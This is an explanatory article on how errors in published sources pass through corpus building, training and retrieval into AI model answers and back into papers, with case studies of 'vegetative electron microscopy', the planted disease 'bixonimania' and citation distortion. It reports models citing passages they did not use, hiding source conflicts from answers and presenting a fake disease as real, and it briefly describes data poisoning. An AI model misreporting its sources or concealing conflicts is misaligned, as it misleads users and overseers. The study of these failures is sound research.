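# How errors in published sources reach AI models and return to the literature

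## The route from a published error to a model and back

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, called a corpus, which usually includes web pages, encyclopedia articles, computer code and scientific papers. Some of that text is wrong because authors miscalculate, printers drop digits, scanning software misreads old pages, and a few researchers invent their data. A "source error" is any false or withdrawn statement in a published text, whatever the cause.

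When a published paper contains an error, other authors can repeat it and cite the paper. Developers then collect the paper and those that cite it into a training corpus. A model trained on that corpus may later repeat the error in an answer, or a search tool may add the faulty paper to the model's prompt when somebody asks a question. If that person pastes the answer into a new paper or web page, the error can enter the next corpus. Researchers have measured several of these steps separately. The whole cycle is harder to observe, but investigators have followed a few real errors through much of it.

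In an invented example, a medical journal publishes a trial of a new blood pressure drug. The patients took 40 milligrams a day, but the paper gives the dose as 60 because the authors copied a figure from an early draft. Eight months later a reader notices the error, and the journal has to correct it.

### What a correction changes

Journals address published errors mainly through retractions and corrections. A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on any of the paper. A corrigendum or an erratum corrects part of a paper and leaves the rest unchanged. Cambridge University Press issues a corrigendum when the mistake is the author's and an erratum when it is the journal's. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs the PubMed index of biomedical papers, calls both errata and gives dosage errors as an example of what they should fix. The trial in the invented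 case was sound, so the journal issues a corrigendum changing 60 to 40.

A correction notice is a new document. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, a publisher must update the paper's PubMed record when the mistake is in the title, the author names or the abstract. When the mistake is in the body of the article or a table, PubMed only links the notice's record to the paper's record. European Union law works similarly. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) explains that an EU corrigendum leaves the original publication unchanged and states what people should read instead.

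The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Corrections and Version Control*, says a journal should also post a new version of the article, date the changes, archive the earlier versions and mark them as out of date. A reader who goes to the journal's site would then find the right dose. But the journal has no control over copies that people have already downloaded or texts that have already used the figure. In the invented case, a review article took the 60 from the trial, a textbook chapter took it from the review, and a hospital put it on a web page without a reference. The corrigendum points only to the first paper in this citation chain, a series of texts in which each takes a claim from an earlier one, often without checking the original.

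### How developers make a corpus

Most developers start with web pages collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. Many use the Common Crawl Foundation's public archive instead of running their own crawler. Developers then extract the text, filter it and remove duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for each step.

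The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents, crawled up to the end of 2024. Software extracted the text, and filters then removed spam, adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, repetitive text and anything not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about two thirds of which were exact copies. The team removed these, then near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different footers, and finally long passages that recurred across the collection, which left about 9.7 billion documents. A classifier scored each one for quality, and the team repeated the best-scoring text several times in the final mix and discarded the worst.

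The team collected scientific papers separately. It crawled 238 million PDF files and converted them to plain text with character-recognition software. After it removed duplicates, private information and files that were mostly tables or numbers, 108 million remained.

Other developers follow much the same order. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a web corpus in which removing exact copies alone cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes similar steps applied to web pages crawled up to October 2025.

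No step in the Olmo account checks statements against the facts. The quality classifier learned from examples of good and ordinary text, so its score reflects how closely a document resembles the good examples. A clearly written paper with one wrong number should score well. *CORTEX* (2026) does list factual accuracy among the criteria on which it compares web-corpus pipelines, but judging whether a paragraph sounds reliable does not establish whether a particular trial used 40 milligrams.

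The same steps can easily separate a paper from its correction. A corrigendum may be only two sentences long, and a filter for short documents can remove it. A journal may put the words "this article has been corrected" in a banner at the top of the page, which extraction software may discard along with headers, footers and menus. The link between the notice and the paper tends to disappear when software converts a page to plain text. Publication dates can also be lost. *CORTEX* reports that a widely used extraction tool does not reliably recover them, and its developers added a second tool to do so.

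Removing duplicates can discard a correction and keep the error. The original trial report and the corrected version differ by one digit, so a program that looks for near-copies will probably treat them as the same document and keep only one. For web pages, the Olmo team kept the copy the crawler had visited last. If the crawler reached the journal's corrected page in March and an uncorrected copy on an author's homepage in June, this rule would keep the uncorrected copy.

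A correction can also come too late for the copy of a source used in training. The Olmo corpus has web pages up to December 2024 but a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so a dose that a Wikipedia editor corrected in the summer of 2023 would still be wrong in that copy. Nobody has counted how many corrections are lost through each of the mechanisms that could lose them. It is easier to check whether the training data contains corrections. Gracia looked through three files of a public training dataset of EU law, 337,204 documents in all, and found no corrigendum in them.

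### Errors from training and errors from a fetched page

In pretraining, the main stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the piece that came next a little more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x from the corpus. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so if the text has "60 milligrams", training makes "60" more likely after a description of the drug. How strongly the model learns a false sentence depends partly on how often the sentence appears in the corpus.

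After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, or on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and responds helpfully. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes pretraining as the stage when a model takes in the errors and outdated information in its training data, up to a fixed cut-off date. Fine-tuning can remove some of these, mainly well-known misconceptions and conspiracy theories. No one is likely to notice a wrong dose for one new drug at this stage.

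Retrieval, unlike training, does not change the model's parameters. When somebody asks a question, a search tool fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model can draw on them in its answer. In the invented case, a nurse asks an assistant for the usual dose of the drug. The assistant may answer 60 because the figure was in its training corpus or because it has just fetched the hospital's web page.

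A fetched document has considerable influence on a model's answer, even when the model would have answered correctly without it. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one whose key fact they had either altered or left unchanged. They altered drug doses by multiplying the true figure by factors from 0.1 to 10. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the model gave the document's answer in 31% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. When only the document was right, the models kept their own wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases.

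Whether the model repeated an error depended on the error's size. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference page gave as 30 milligrams. GPT-4o answered 20 without the page, 45 when the page was altered to say 45, and 20 again when it was altered to say 300. A model is therefore more likely to repeat a number that is one and a half times the correct one, such as 60 for 40, than one with a misplaced decimal point, because it looks reasonable.

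Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude model, on questions that all five could answer reliably without help. When given a document arguing for a wrong answer, the models mostly followed it in multiple-choice tests, except on one older set of questions whose false claims were easy to spot. Only about a third of the answers mentioned any conflict. Some models mentioned it in their hidden reasoning but not in the answer.

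The remedy depends on how the error reached the assistant. If the assistant took the 60 from the hospital's page, the hospital can correct the page, and the answer can change as soon as the search tool fetches the new version. If the 60 is in the model's parameters, correcting the page will not remove it. The developer has to train a new model on better text, fine-tune the existing one, or attempt unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove a chosen piece of knowledge. Putting a correct document in the prompt is quicker, and the *ClashEval* figures suggest that it usually works, but it does not change the parameters, so the wrong dose can come back when the prompt does not include the document.

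A citation doesn't reliably show whether an answer came from the model's training or from the source it cites. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a fact, such as a date, in every passage that a search tool had supplied, then asked the question again. If a model still gave the original fact, it must have remembered it from training. This happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, across six fairly small open models, though the exact rate depends on how far the researchers moved the dates. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims still carried a citation to passages that no longer contained the original fact. The nurse could therefore receive the old figure of 60 with a citation to the corrected paper.

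### Copied, made-up and planted errors

The wrong dose discussed so far is a copied error, meaning that somebody published it and the model repeated it. In principle, a person with access to the corpus or the fetched page can find the sentence it came from.

A model can also produce a false statement that no text contains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why this should happen even with a corpus free of errors. Their argument starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that sorts badly must also generate badly, and they prove a lower limit on how badly:

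error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones, so their ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong. For a birthday, 364 dates are false and one is true. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the chosen threshold, and pretraining tends to keep it small. That leaves the problem of sorting valid statements from false ones. A model can learn the patterns of grammar, but birthdays have no pattern, so it can't sort the true ones from the false ones unless it has seen them often enough in training.

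The proof gives a rough rule for arbitrary facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The limit applies before fine-tuning, which could in principle teach a model to say that it does not know. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most tests give no credit for such an answer, so developers who select models by their scores end up favouring those that guess.

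A new drug with a single published trial is close to the birthday case. Asked for its dose, a model might answer 50, a figure that appears in no paper, and correcting the literature would not prevent that error. The model might also arrive at the misprinted figure, 60, by guessing. A wrong answer that matches a misprint is therefore evidence of copying but not proof, especially when only a few round numbers are plausible.

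Planted errors are false statements that somebody puts into a text so that a model will take them up. When the target is the training data, researchers call this data poisoning. Some people plant errors as tests. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), for example, includes instructions for inserting exactly one wrong dose or one wrong timing into a health answer to see whether automatic graders detect it. A fraudulent paper is different because its author usually means to deceive a journal and its readers, so a model that repeats it has copied an ordinary source error. In the invented case, a rival company might post fifty pages giving the dose as 60. A model would handle them like any other text. The error would be hard to remove because nobody would issue a corrigendum for those pages and the company could post fifty more.

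### From the answer back to the corpus

The nurse uses the assistant's answer in a leaflet for patients, and the hospital puts the leaflet online. A doctor asks a similar question and pastes the reply into the introduction of a paper. Both passages are model-written text, meaning text that a language model has generated or substantially revised, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Because each passage states the dose in new words, software that looks for near-copies will not match them with the original trial report, so both can enter the next corpus as further documents that give the dose as 60. If they went online in the spring of 2025, they were too late for the Olmo corpus, which stops at the end of 2024, but a crawl running to October 2025 could have included them.

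The error can also return to training data without passing through the web. Developers make synthetic data, which is text written by models for training. For instance, they may have one model turn papers into questions and answers for another. A model given the uncorrected trial report would write a question about the drug's dose and give 60 as the answer.

There is less evidence for this last part of the route than for the earlier parts. Gracia found officially corrected errors still present in training datasets and on ordinary web pages, but did not measure their return through generated text and lists it only as a plausible consequence. Measuring it would require showing that a model produced a particular false sentence on a web page and got it from a particular source. Readers can't see either in the leaflet, which cites nothing.

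## Two errors followed from source to model and back

Two errors are documented well enough to trace along most of this route. One is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which got into scientific papers by accident. The other is "bixonimania", a skin disease that a Swedish researcher made up in 2024 to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Both are easier to trace than a wrong dose, because hardly anyone would write either term without having seen it elsewhere.

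A link in such a chain is "shown" if a dated document or a repeatable test establishes it, "inferred" if it fits the evidence but other explanations do too, and "unknown" if there is no evidence either way. Dates settle many links, because a text cannot come from a source that did not yet exist.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

A scanning electron microscope makes an image of a surface by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. There is no such thing as a vegetative electron microscope, but in November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus noticed the phrase in a paper about breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater. He left a comment on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who hunts for fraudulent research. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found several more papers with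 the phrase, most by authors in Iran. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, told the story in February 2025 in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

Magazinov guessed that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. At one point "vegetative", from a passage about cell walls, appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found the same accident in two papers from the 1950s, both in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. A Google search for the phrase also returns the 1959 article, although its author never wrote it, so the searchable text behind the scan probably contains the merged line. It is less clear whether anybody took the phrase from there.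 A scan made after the first paper to use the phrase could not be that paper's source, but neither account gives the date of the scan.

The phrase may instead have come from a translation error. Snoswell and colleagues found it in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. In Persian, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, which a typist could misplace or a translator could misread. This would explain why so many of the authors were in Iran, and why the phrase appears where "scanning electron microscopy" belongs. When the publisher MDPI corrected one of the papers, it made exactly that substitution. The scan explains neither pattern, so a translation error is the better explanation for the early papers. It is still an inference, and both accidents may have happened, as Snoswell and colleagues think.

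Magazinov also suggested that an AI model had learned the phrase from the scan and put it into machine-written text, which a network of fraudsters then copied. This cannot be how the phrase originated, because OpenAI released GPT-3, the earliest model known to produce it, in 2020, after both Iranian papers appeared. A model could still have helped spread it later. The ibuprofen paper appeared in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public at the end of that November, so its authors did not use ChatGPT. They could have used an earlier writing tool built on GPT-3, but there is no evidence that they did.

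Nicholas Wise, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, matched the ibuprofen paper to a Persian-language advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered places on the paper's author list. Such offers are typical of paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell authorship of them. A mill that reuses its own text can spread a phrase through many papers without using a language model.

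Publishers disagreed about what to do. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, citing nonstandard phrases and compromised peer review, among other problems. Elsevier at first defended a February 2024 paper that described using "vegetative electron microscopy" on bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov replied that cellulose made by bacteria is hardly a vegetative structure. The paper's senior author was himself an editor at the journal. Elsevier later issued a correction, but for at least a year any crawler could collect the paper with no warning attached. By April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues had counted 22 papers with the phrase on Google Scholar.

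### What a completion test can show

To test whether models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most likely completions from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained the nonsense phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 made the same error.

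This is good evidence that the later models' training data contained the phrase. A model trained only on ordinary scientific English should be more likely to produce "scanning" or "transmission", the two common kinds of electron microscopy. The evidence is stronger if the snippet stops before "vegetative", because the model then has to supply the strange word itself. If the snippet stops just after that word, the model only has to add "electron microscopy", which is much easier to guess in a text about microscopes.

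The test cannot identify the document that the model learned from. OpenAI has not published GPT-3's corpus, so Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about each model's training data and named Common Crawl as the most likely source. This inference is sensible, because BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, and GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while most of GPT-3's text came from Common Crawl. But GPT-3 also has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models memorize rare strings better, so the phrase may have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 memorizing it. With an open corpus, an investigator could search for the phrase directly.

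The published results also cannot show whether GPT-3 learned the error from the scan or from the Persian papers, since it came after both. A more specific test might distinguish them by giving a model one merged line from the scan, left half and right half together, and checking whether it continues with the next merged line. Only the faulty scan contains that sequence, so a model that reproduced it must have learned from the scan or a copy of it.

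It is not known whether the phrase reached new papers through the models. It became more common in the 2020s, which could have happened because researchers were using models that had learned it, because a paper mill was recycling old text, or because more translators missed the dot. A completion test can't show which explanation is right, because it examines only the model and not how the papers were written.

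The test is also getting harder to repeat. News articles have been explaining the phrase since February 2025, and newer corpora will include them. A model trained in 2026 may complete the phrase because it has learned about the error. These articles also complicate a clean-up, because, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, a filter that deleted every page with the phrase would delete their article too.

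### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, avoided some of these problems by planting an error herself, so she knew when and where the false term first appeared. She was teaching students how language models are made and wanted an example they could follow through the whole system. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she described designing the fake disease with Common Crawl in mind. She invented a university and a researcher because she expected such sources to look credible, and she mentioned the disease in blog posts.

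Bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Her team described it in posts on the blogging site Medium and then in two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), gave the condition's frequency as 1 in 90,000 people. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), described a trial of blue light on 50 people.

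Neither preprint was hard to recognise as fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and the funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The first preprint contains the statement that "this entire paper is made up", and the second describes its participants as "made-up individuals". Both list the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. But the open admissions are all in the body text. The second preprint's abstract has only one obvious joke, a mention of skin types Q and Z, which readers would get only if they knew that the scale runs from I to VI.

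| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 or 16 March 2024 (records differ by a day) | First post about bixonimania on Medium |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT discuss the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint goes online, 11 days after submission |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint goes online, two days after submission |
| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites the second preprint |
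| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease probably made up, then a few days later calls it real |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes Chris Stokel-Walker's report on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. These answers come from Stokel-Walker's report, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of them.

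### Training or retrieval

The experiment is often told as a story about training data. The dates point elsewhere. For a model to learn a false statement in pretraining, several things have to happen in order:

published → crawled → training cut-off → model released → answer given

For retrieval the sequence is shorter:

published → indexed by a search engine → answer given

The first sequence normally takes many months, while the second can take hours. The Olmo team, for example, published its model nearly a year after its last web crawl. In April 2024 the first Medium post was between two and seven weeks old. OpenAI's newest model that month, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had a training cut-off of December 2023, about three months before the post existed. Pretraining is therefore very unlikely to explain these first answers. Copilot was built around Microsoft's Bing search engine and could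 have fetched the post directly.

The preprints can't account for most of that month's answers either. The first went online at 10:49 a.m. on 26 April, so it was public for less than five days of April. Any earlier answer must have drawn on the Medium posts or on the user's question alone. One answer does seem to come from the preprint. According to Homiletix, a blog that retold the *Nature* report, the AI search engine Perplexity gave the frequency of the disease as one in 90,000, the figure in the preprint's abstract. The Medium posts may have contained the same figure, which would weaken the link, but they are no longer online.

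People most easily overlook the user's question as an explanation for a chatbot's answer. Some of the prompts named bixonimania, while others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. A chatbot asked about a rare disease by name may accept that the disease exists and improvise. Copilot could have called the condition intriguing and rare without any source. Gemini's mention of blue light is more specific and must have come from a planted text, unless the prompt had already mentioned it. The best evidence that the planted texts reached a chatbot is an answer that includes the word "bixonimania" when the user has only described symptoms. Nobody used the word before March 2024, so the chatbot must have got it from the planted texts or from something derived from them.

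Osmanovic Thunström did get such answers, though not easily. She told Scientific American that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. Some retellings omit this, including one by Homiletix, which says chatbots give the diagnosis to anyone who enters "sore, itch, red eyes". Her account shows that the planted texts reached the chatbot, but not whether they did so through training or search. She did not date the conversation, and by 2025 either was possible.

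### The paper that cited a made-up disease

The human part of the chain is partly documented. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, a condition they abbreviated to POM. They found that patients with more severe discolouration spent more time at screens. Just after discussing this result, they wrote, "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", and cited the second preprint. The paper passed peer review at *Cureus* with an invented disease supporting a finding from real patients.

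How the authors found the preprint is unknown. They may have asked a chatbot about screens and dark circles, or found the preprint through an ordinary search and read only the abstract. Later accounts tend to leave out this uncertainty. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, turns a reasonable suspicion into a statement of fact when it says that human researchers spread the fake disease because they relied on AI output. It cites the *Nature* report, but the authors' citation of the fake preprint can't establish how they found it.

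*Cureus* retracted the paper sixteen months after publication, after *Nature* had asked about it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which gives the reason as "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Osmanovic Thunström believes that the paper had meanwhile made the disease more credible to chatbots, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. If she is right, the error went from source to model to literature and back to a model. The last step is plausible, since a search tool could fetch the *Cureus* paper as easily as the preprint, but it is an inference with less evidence behind it than the earlier steps, and she gave no comparison of chatbot answers from before and after November 2024.

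In March 2026, ChatGPT first described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then within days described it as real. OpenAI responded that its models had become better at giving accurate medical information and that tests from before GPT-5 do not reflect what users get now. That is a fair objection to relying on the 2024 answers, but it does not apply to those from March 2026, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025. Two answers are too few to estimate how often the current product makes the mistake. The change could have come from a different model version, a search that ran on one day and not the other, or the ordinary randomness in how chatbots generate text.

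That test has since lost most of its value. After the *Nature* report, pages explaining the hoax quickly outnumbered the planted ones, so a chatbot's answer that bixonimania is fake may now come from a retrieved page that explains the hoax.

### Records that would prove each link

Most of the gaps in these two cases come from records that nobody kept or published. To prove that a source reached a corpus, an investigator needs a dated copy of the page as the crawler saved it. Common Crawl publishes an index of its captures by web address and time, so anyone can check whether it collected a given page and what the page contained that day. For the 1959 article, the investigator needs to check the text that the software extracted, because the page image is correct. Even a dated capture proves only that the text was available to developers, who may have filtered the page out.

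The exact model version matters as much as the date, because OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT many times. A useful record gives the version and its stated training cut-off. A source published after the cut-off can't have been in the pretraining data, but developers sometimes fine-tune a model on newer text. A gap of a few weeks is therefore weaker evidence than a gap of a year that the model wasn't trained on the source.

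To tell whether an error came from training or retrieval, an investigator has to ask the same version of a chatbot the same question with search off and with search on, and save the list of pages it fetched. This would have been easy in April 2024. If the chatbot brought up "bixonimania" in reply to symptoms only when search was on, it had fetched the term, but if the term came up with search off, the model had learned it in training. Abbas and colleagues showed that citations are a poor substitute for this comparison.

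The investigator should save the whole conversation with each answer, because a leading question can produce the term, and record the time zone, because a preprint may have gone online within a day of the conversation. The investigator should also repeat each question many times and add a control, such as several invented diseases that nobody has published. If a model accepted the unpublished names as real in 30 of 100 conversations and bixonimania in 33, the planted texts would explain very little of its acceptance of bixonimania. They would explain nearly all of it if the model accepted the unpublished names in only 2. Systematic tests of chatbots on retracted papers need a similar baseline.

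Tracing an error from a chatbot to a new paper depends on records that the authors hold, such as dated drafts and chat histories, which a journal can request when it investigates a suspicious citation. Without them, shared wording may help. The phrase "emerging form" in the *Cureus* paper does not occur in the preprint it cites. If a chatbot answer saved before the paper's publication contained the same phrase, that would suggest the authors got it from a chatbot, though the phrase is common enough for this to be a coincidence.

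Anyone who plants another tracer could make it much easier to tell which document an answer came from by giving each one a different detail. If the first Medium post had put the frequency of bixonimania at 1 in 70,000 and the second preprint at 1 in 110,000, an answer of 1 in 90,000 would have pointed to the first preprint.

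## Tracing a cited claim back to its source

Few errors contain a planted detail that identifies their source. Most false claims have an ordinary citation or none, so an investigator has to work back from paper to paper until there is no earlier source to check. Researchers developed this method on papers written before chatbots existed, but it works just as well on a claim for which a chatbot has given a reference.

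### From a sentence to its source

An investigator tracing the claim that opioid painkillers rarely cause addiction first writes down exactly what the text asserts, including which patients it covers, in what setting, and with how much certainty. "Patients who take opioids for chronic pain rarely become addicted" is specific enough to check, but almost any reassuring study could seem to support a vague claim like "Opioids are safe."

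The next step is to follow each citation back to its source. A sentence with three references needs three searches, since one reference may support only half of it. The search rarely ends at a review article, because its authors usually took the claim from somebody else. It ends at a paper that reports its own data, or at a text that gives no source. Sometimes no document turns up. For example, many authors wrote that a US surgeon general had said medicine had conquered infectious diseases. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traces the remark to people's recollections of a speech two decades earlier, whose transcript nobody could find.

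Hundreds of citations for the opioid claim lead to a letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. The investigator then has to read the letter itself. Becker writes in an editorial for the medical journal *BMJ* that the five-sentence letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. The letter had no data on people who took opioids at home for months.

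The investigator compares the two texts and records what changed between them. CBS News quotes a later paper that cited the letter and described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". That description omits the hospital setting and changes a low rate to zero. If the claim passed through several papers, the investigator compares each one with the source it cites, because the change may have happened in the middle of the chain.

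The last step is to map which later papers depend on the altered claim. Leung and colleagues did this in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017). They collected all 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017, and two reviewers independently judged how each one presented the letter's conclusions. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that 72% used the letter as evidence that addiction is rare, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. The true number of dependent papers must be higher, because a citation index misses papers that cite a review of the letter or repeat its claim without a reference. *Micropublications* proposes a data format in which authors would cite individual claims instead of whole papers, which would make such maps easier to build.

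The letter may have been accurate about its own patients, so the journal had nothing to retract and published an editor's note about it instead. Leung and colleagues wrote that they believed the citations had "contributed to the North American opioid crisis" by easing doctors' concerns. They had counted how authors used the letter, which can't show how many prescriptions followed. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* turned their belief into a statement that misrepresentations of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing. Inverse, another news outlet, described the letter as being about patients with chronic pain, the mistake Leung and colleagues had just documented.

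### Mapping a whole network of papers

Working backwards finds only the papers that somebody cited. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, avoided this problem by searching for every paper on a claim before looking at who cited whom. The claim concerned inclusion body myositis, a disease that damages muscles. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres.

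Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, screened 766 papers and found 242 with statements on the claim. He extracted each statement and the references cited with it, 675 citations in all. He then classified the papers as reports of relevant experiments, reviews, descriptions of animal or cell models, or other, and the citations as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data.

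Ten papers had data on whether the protein was present in patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or refuted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to these ten. Two of the other six came from the same laboratory, so other authors were not simply ignoring a rival group. Anyone who started from a recent review and worked backwards would probably have missed all six.

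Greenberg gave names to the ways in which citations had distorted the evidence.

| Distortion | What authors do | Example in the amyloid papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Leave out papers whose data conflict with the claim | Six conflicting papers received 6% of 214 citations |
| Amplification | Cite papers that have no data on the claim | 95% of citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group |
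| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers treated a study as confirmation, although it found no amyloid in three of five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | Deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that do come first |
| Dead end citation | Cite a paper that does not address the claim | Nine of 37 citations about the timing of the deposits |
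| Back door invention | Cite abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

He also described "title invention", in which a paper's title announces an experimental result that the paper does not report.

A citation path is a chain of citations from one paper to another, and the number of paths grows much faster than the number of citations. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, 40 paths run through that review. By 2007 the amyloid claim had 636 supportive citations but 220,553 supportive paths, 63% of them through a single review. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. Path counts are useful for finding influential papers, but they exaggerate a claim's independent support. Citation counts are more relevant to what a language model would learn, because repetition matters in training. A corpus of these papers would contain about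 30 supportive citations for each critical one.

To test whether citation bias could explain why the claim was accepted, Greenberg built a simulated network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the conflicting data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities by the same mathematical measure he had used to identify the four supportive ones. This is strong evidence about how the claim gained acceptance, but Greenberg did not test whether it is true. He also chose this claim himself, so his percentages don't measure how common such distortions are in medicine generally.

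### Spinach and the misplaced decimal point

A correction can be as poorly sourced as the error it replaces. According to a popular story, people overrate spinach as a source of iron because a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point. Ole Bjørn Rekdal, a Norwegian researcher, traced this story in *Academic Urban Legends* (2014). He started with a text by an author named Larsson, who was warning readers about careless scholarship and cited an article by the physician T. J. Hamblin for the story. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *This is the new myth*, Rekdal looked up the article and found that Hamblin had told the story differently, dating the error to the 1890s and its discovery to the 1930s.

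Hamblin's *Fake!* (1981), a Christmas article about scientific fraud, was no better documented. Hamblin wrote that German chemists had shown that "the original workers had put the decimal point in the wrong place", but he named no chemist or publication, and his closing list of sources has nothing on spinach. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, concluded from Rekdal's work that the decimal story had as many mistakes and unsupported statements as the tale it supposedly corrected.

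Rekdal drew on the criminologist Mike Sutton, who had suspected in 2010 that Hamblin invented the decimal error. Sutton then found the story in earlier writing by Arnold Bender, which he quotes in *The Dysology Hypothesis* (2010). Bender had written that the fame of spinach "appears to have been based on a misplaced decimal point", while Hamblin wrote that German chemists "had shown" the error. This change from a tentative claim to a fact looks like Greenberg's citation transmutation, except that Hamblin did not cite Bender. Nobody has established that Hamblin got the story from Bender, and 29 years later Hamblin could not remember his source.

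Bender said that a Professor "Schupan" had repeated the spinach analyses in 1937. Mielewczik and Moll (2016), in *Spinach in Blunderland*, identified him as Werner Schuphan, who measured the iron in 127 spinach plants between 1935 and 1958 but never reported a decimal error. They think the decimal-error story probably began with a 1934 German textbook, which pointed out that some authors' iron figures were more than ten times higher than others'. Such a gap can arise without any error because spinach is mostly water, so iron makes up a much larger share of its dried weight. A 1912 textbook gave one chemist's figure as 0.0045% of fresh spinach and another's as 0.045% of dried spinach, and a hasty reader could easily mistake the difference for a misplaced decimal point.

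Joachim Dagg has a different explanation. In *The wrong old narrative*, he reports a real decimal error in a 1939 article in *Science*, about dried peas and beans, and suggests that Bender misremembered it as being about spinach. Both explanations fit the dates. Choosing between them would require evidence of what Bender had read.

### How many citers copied the reference

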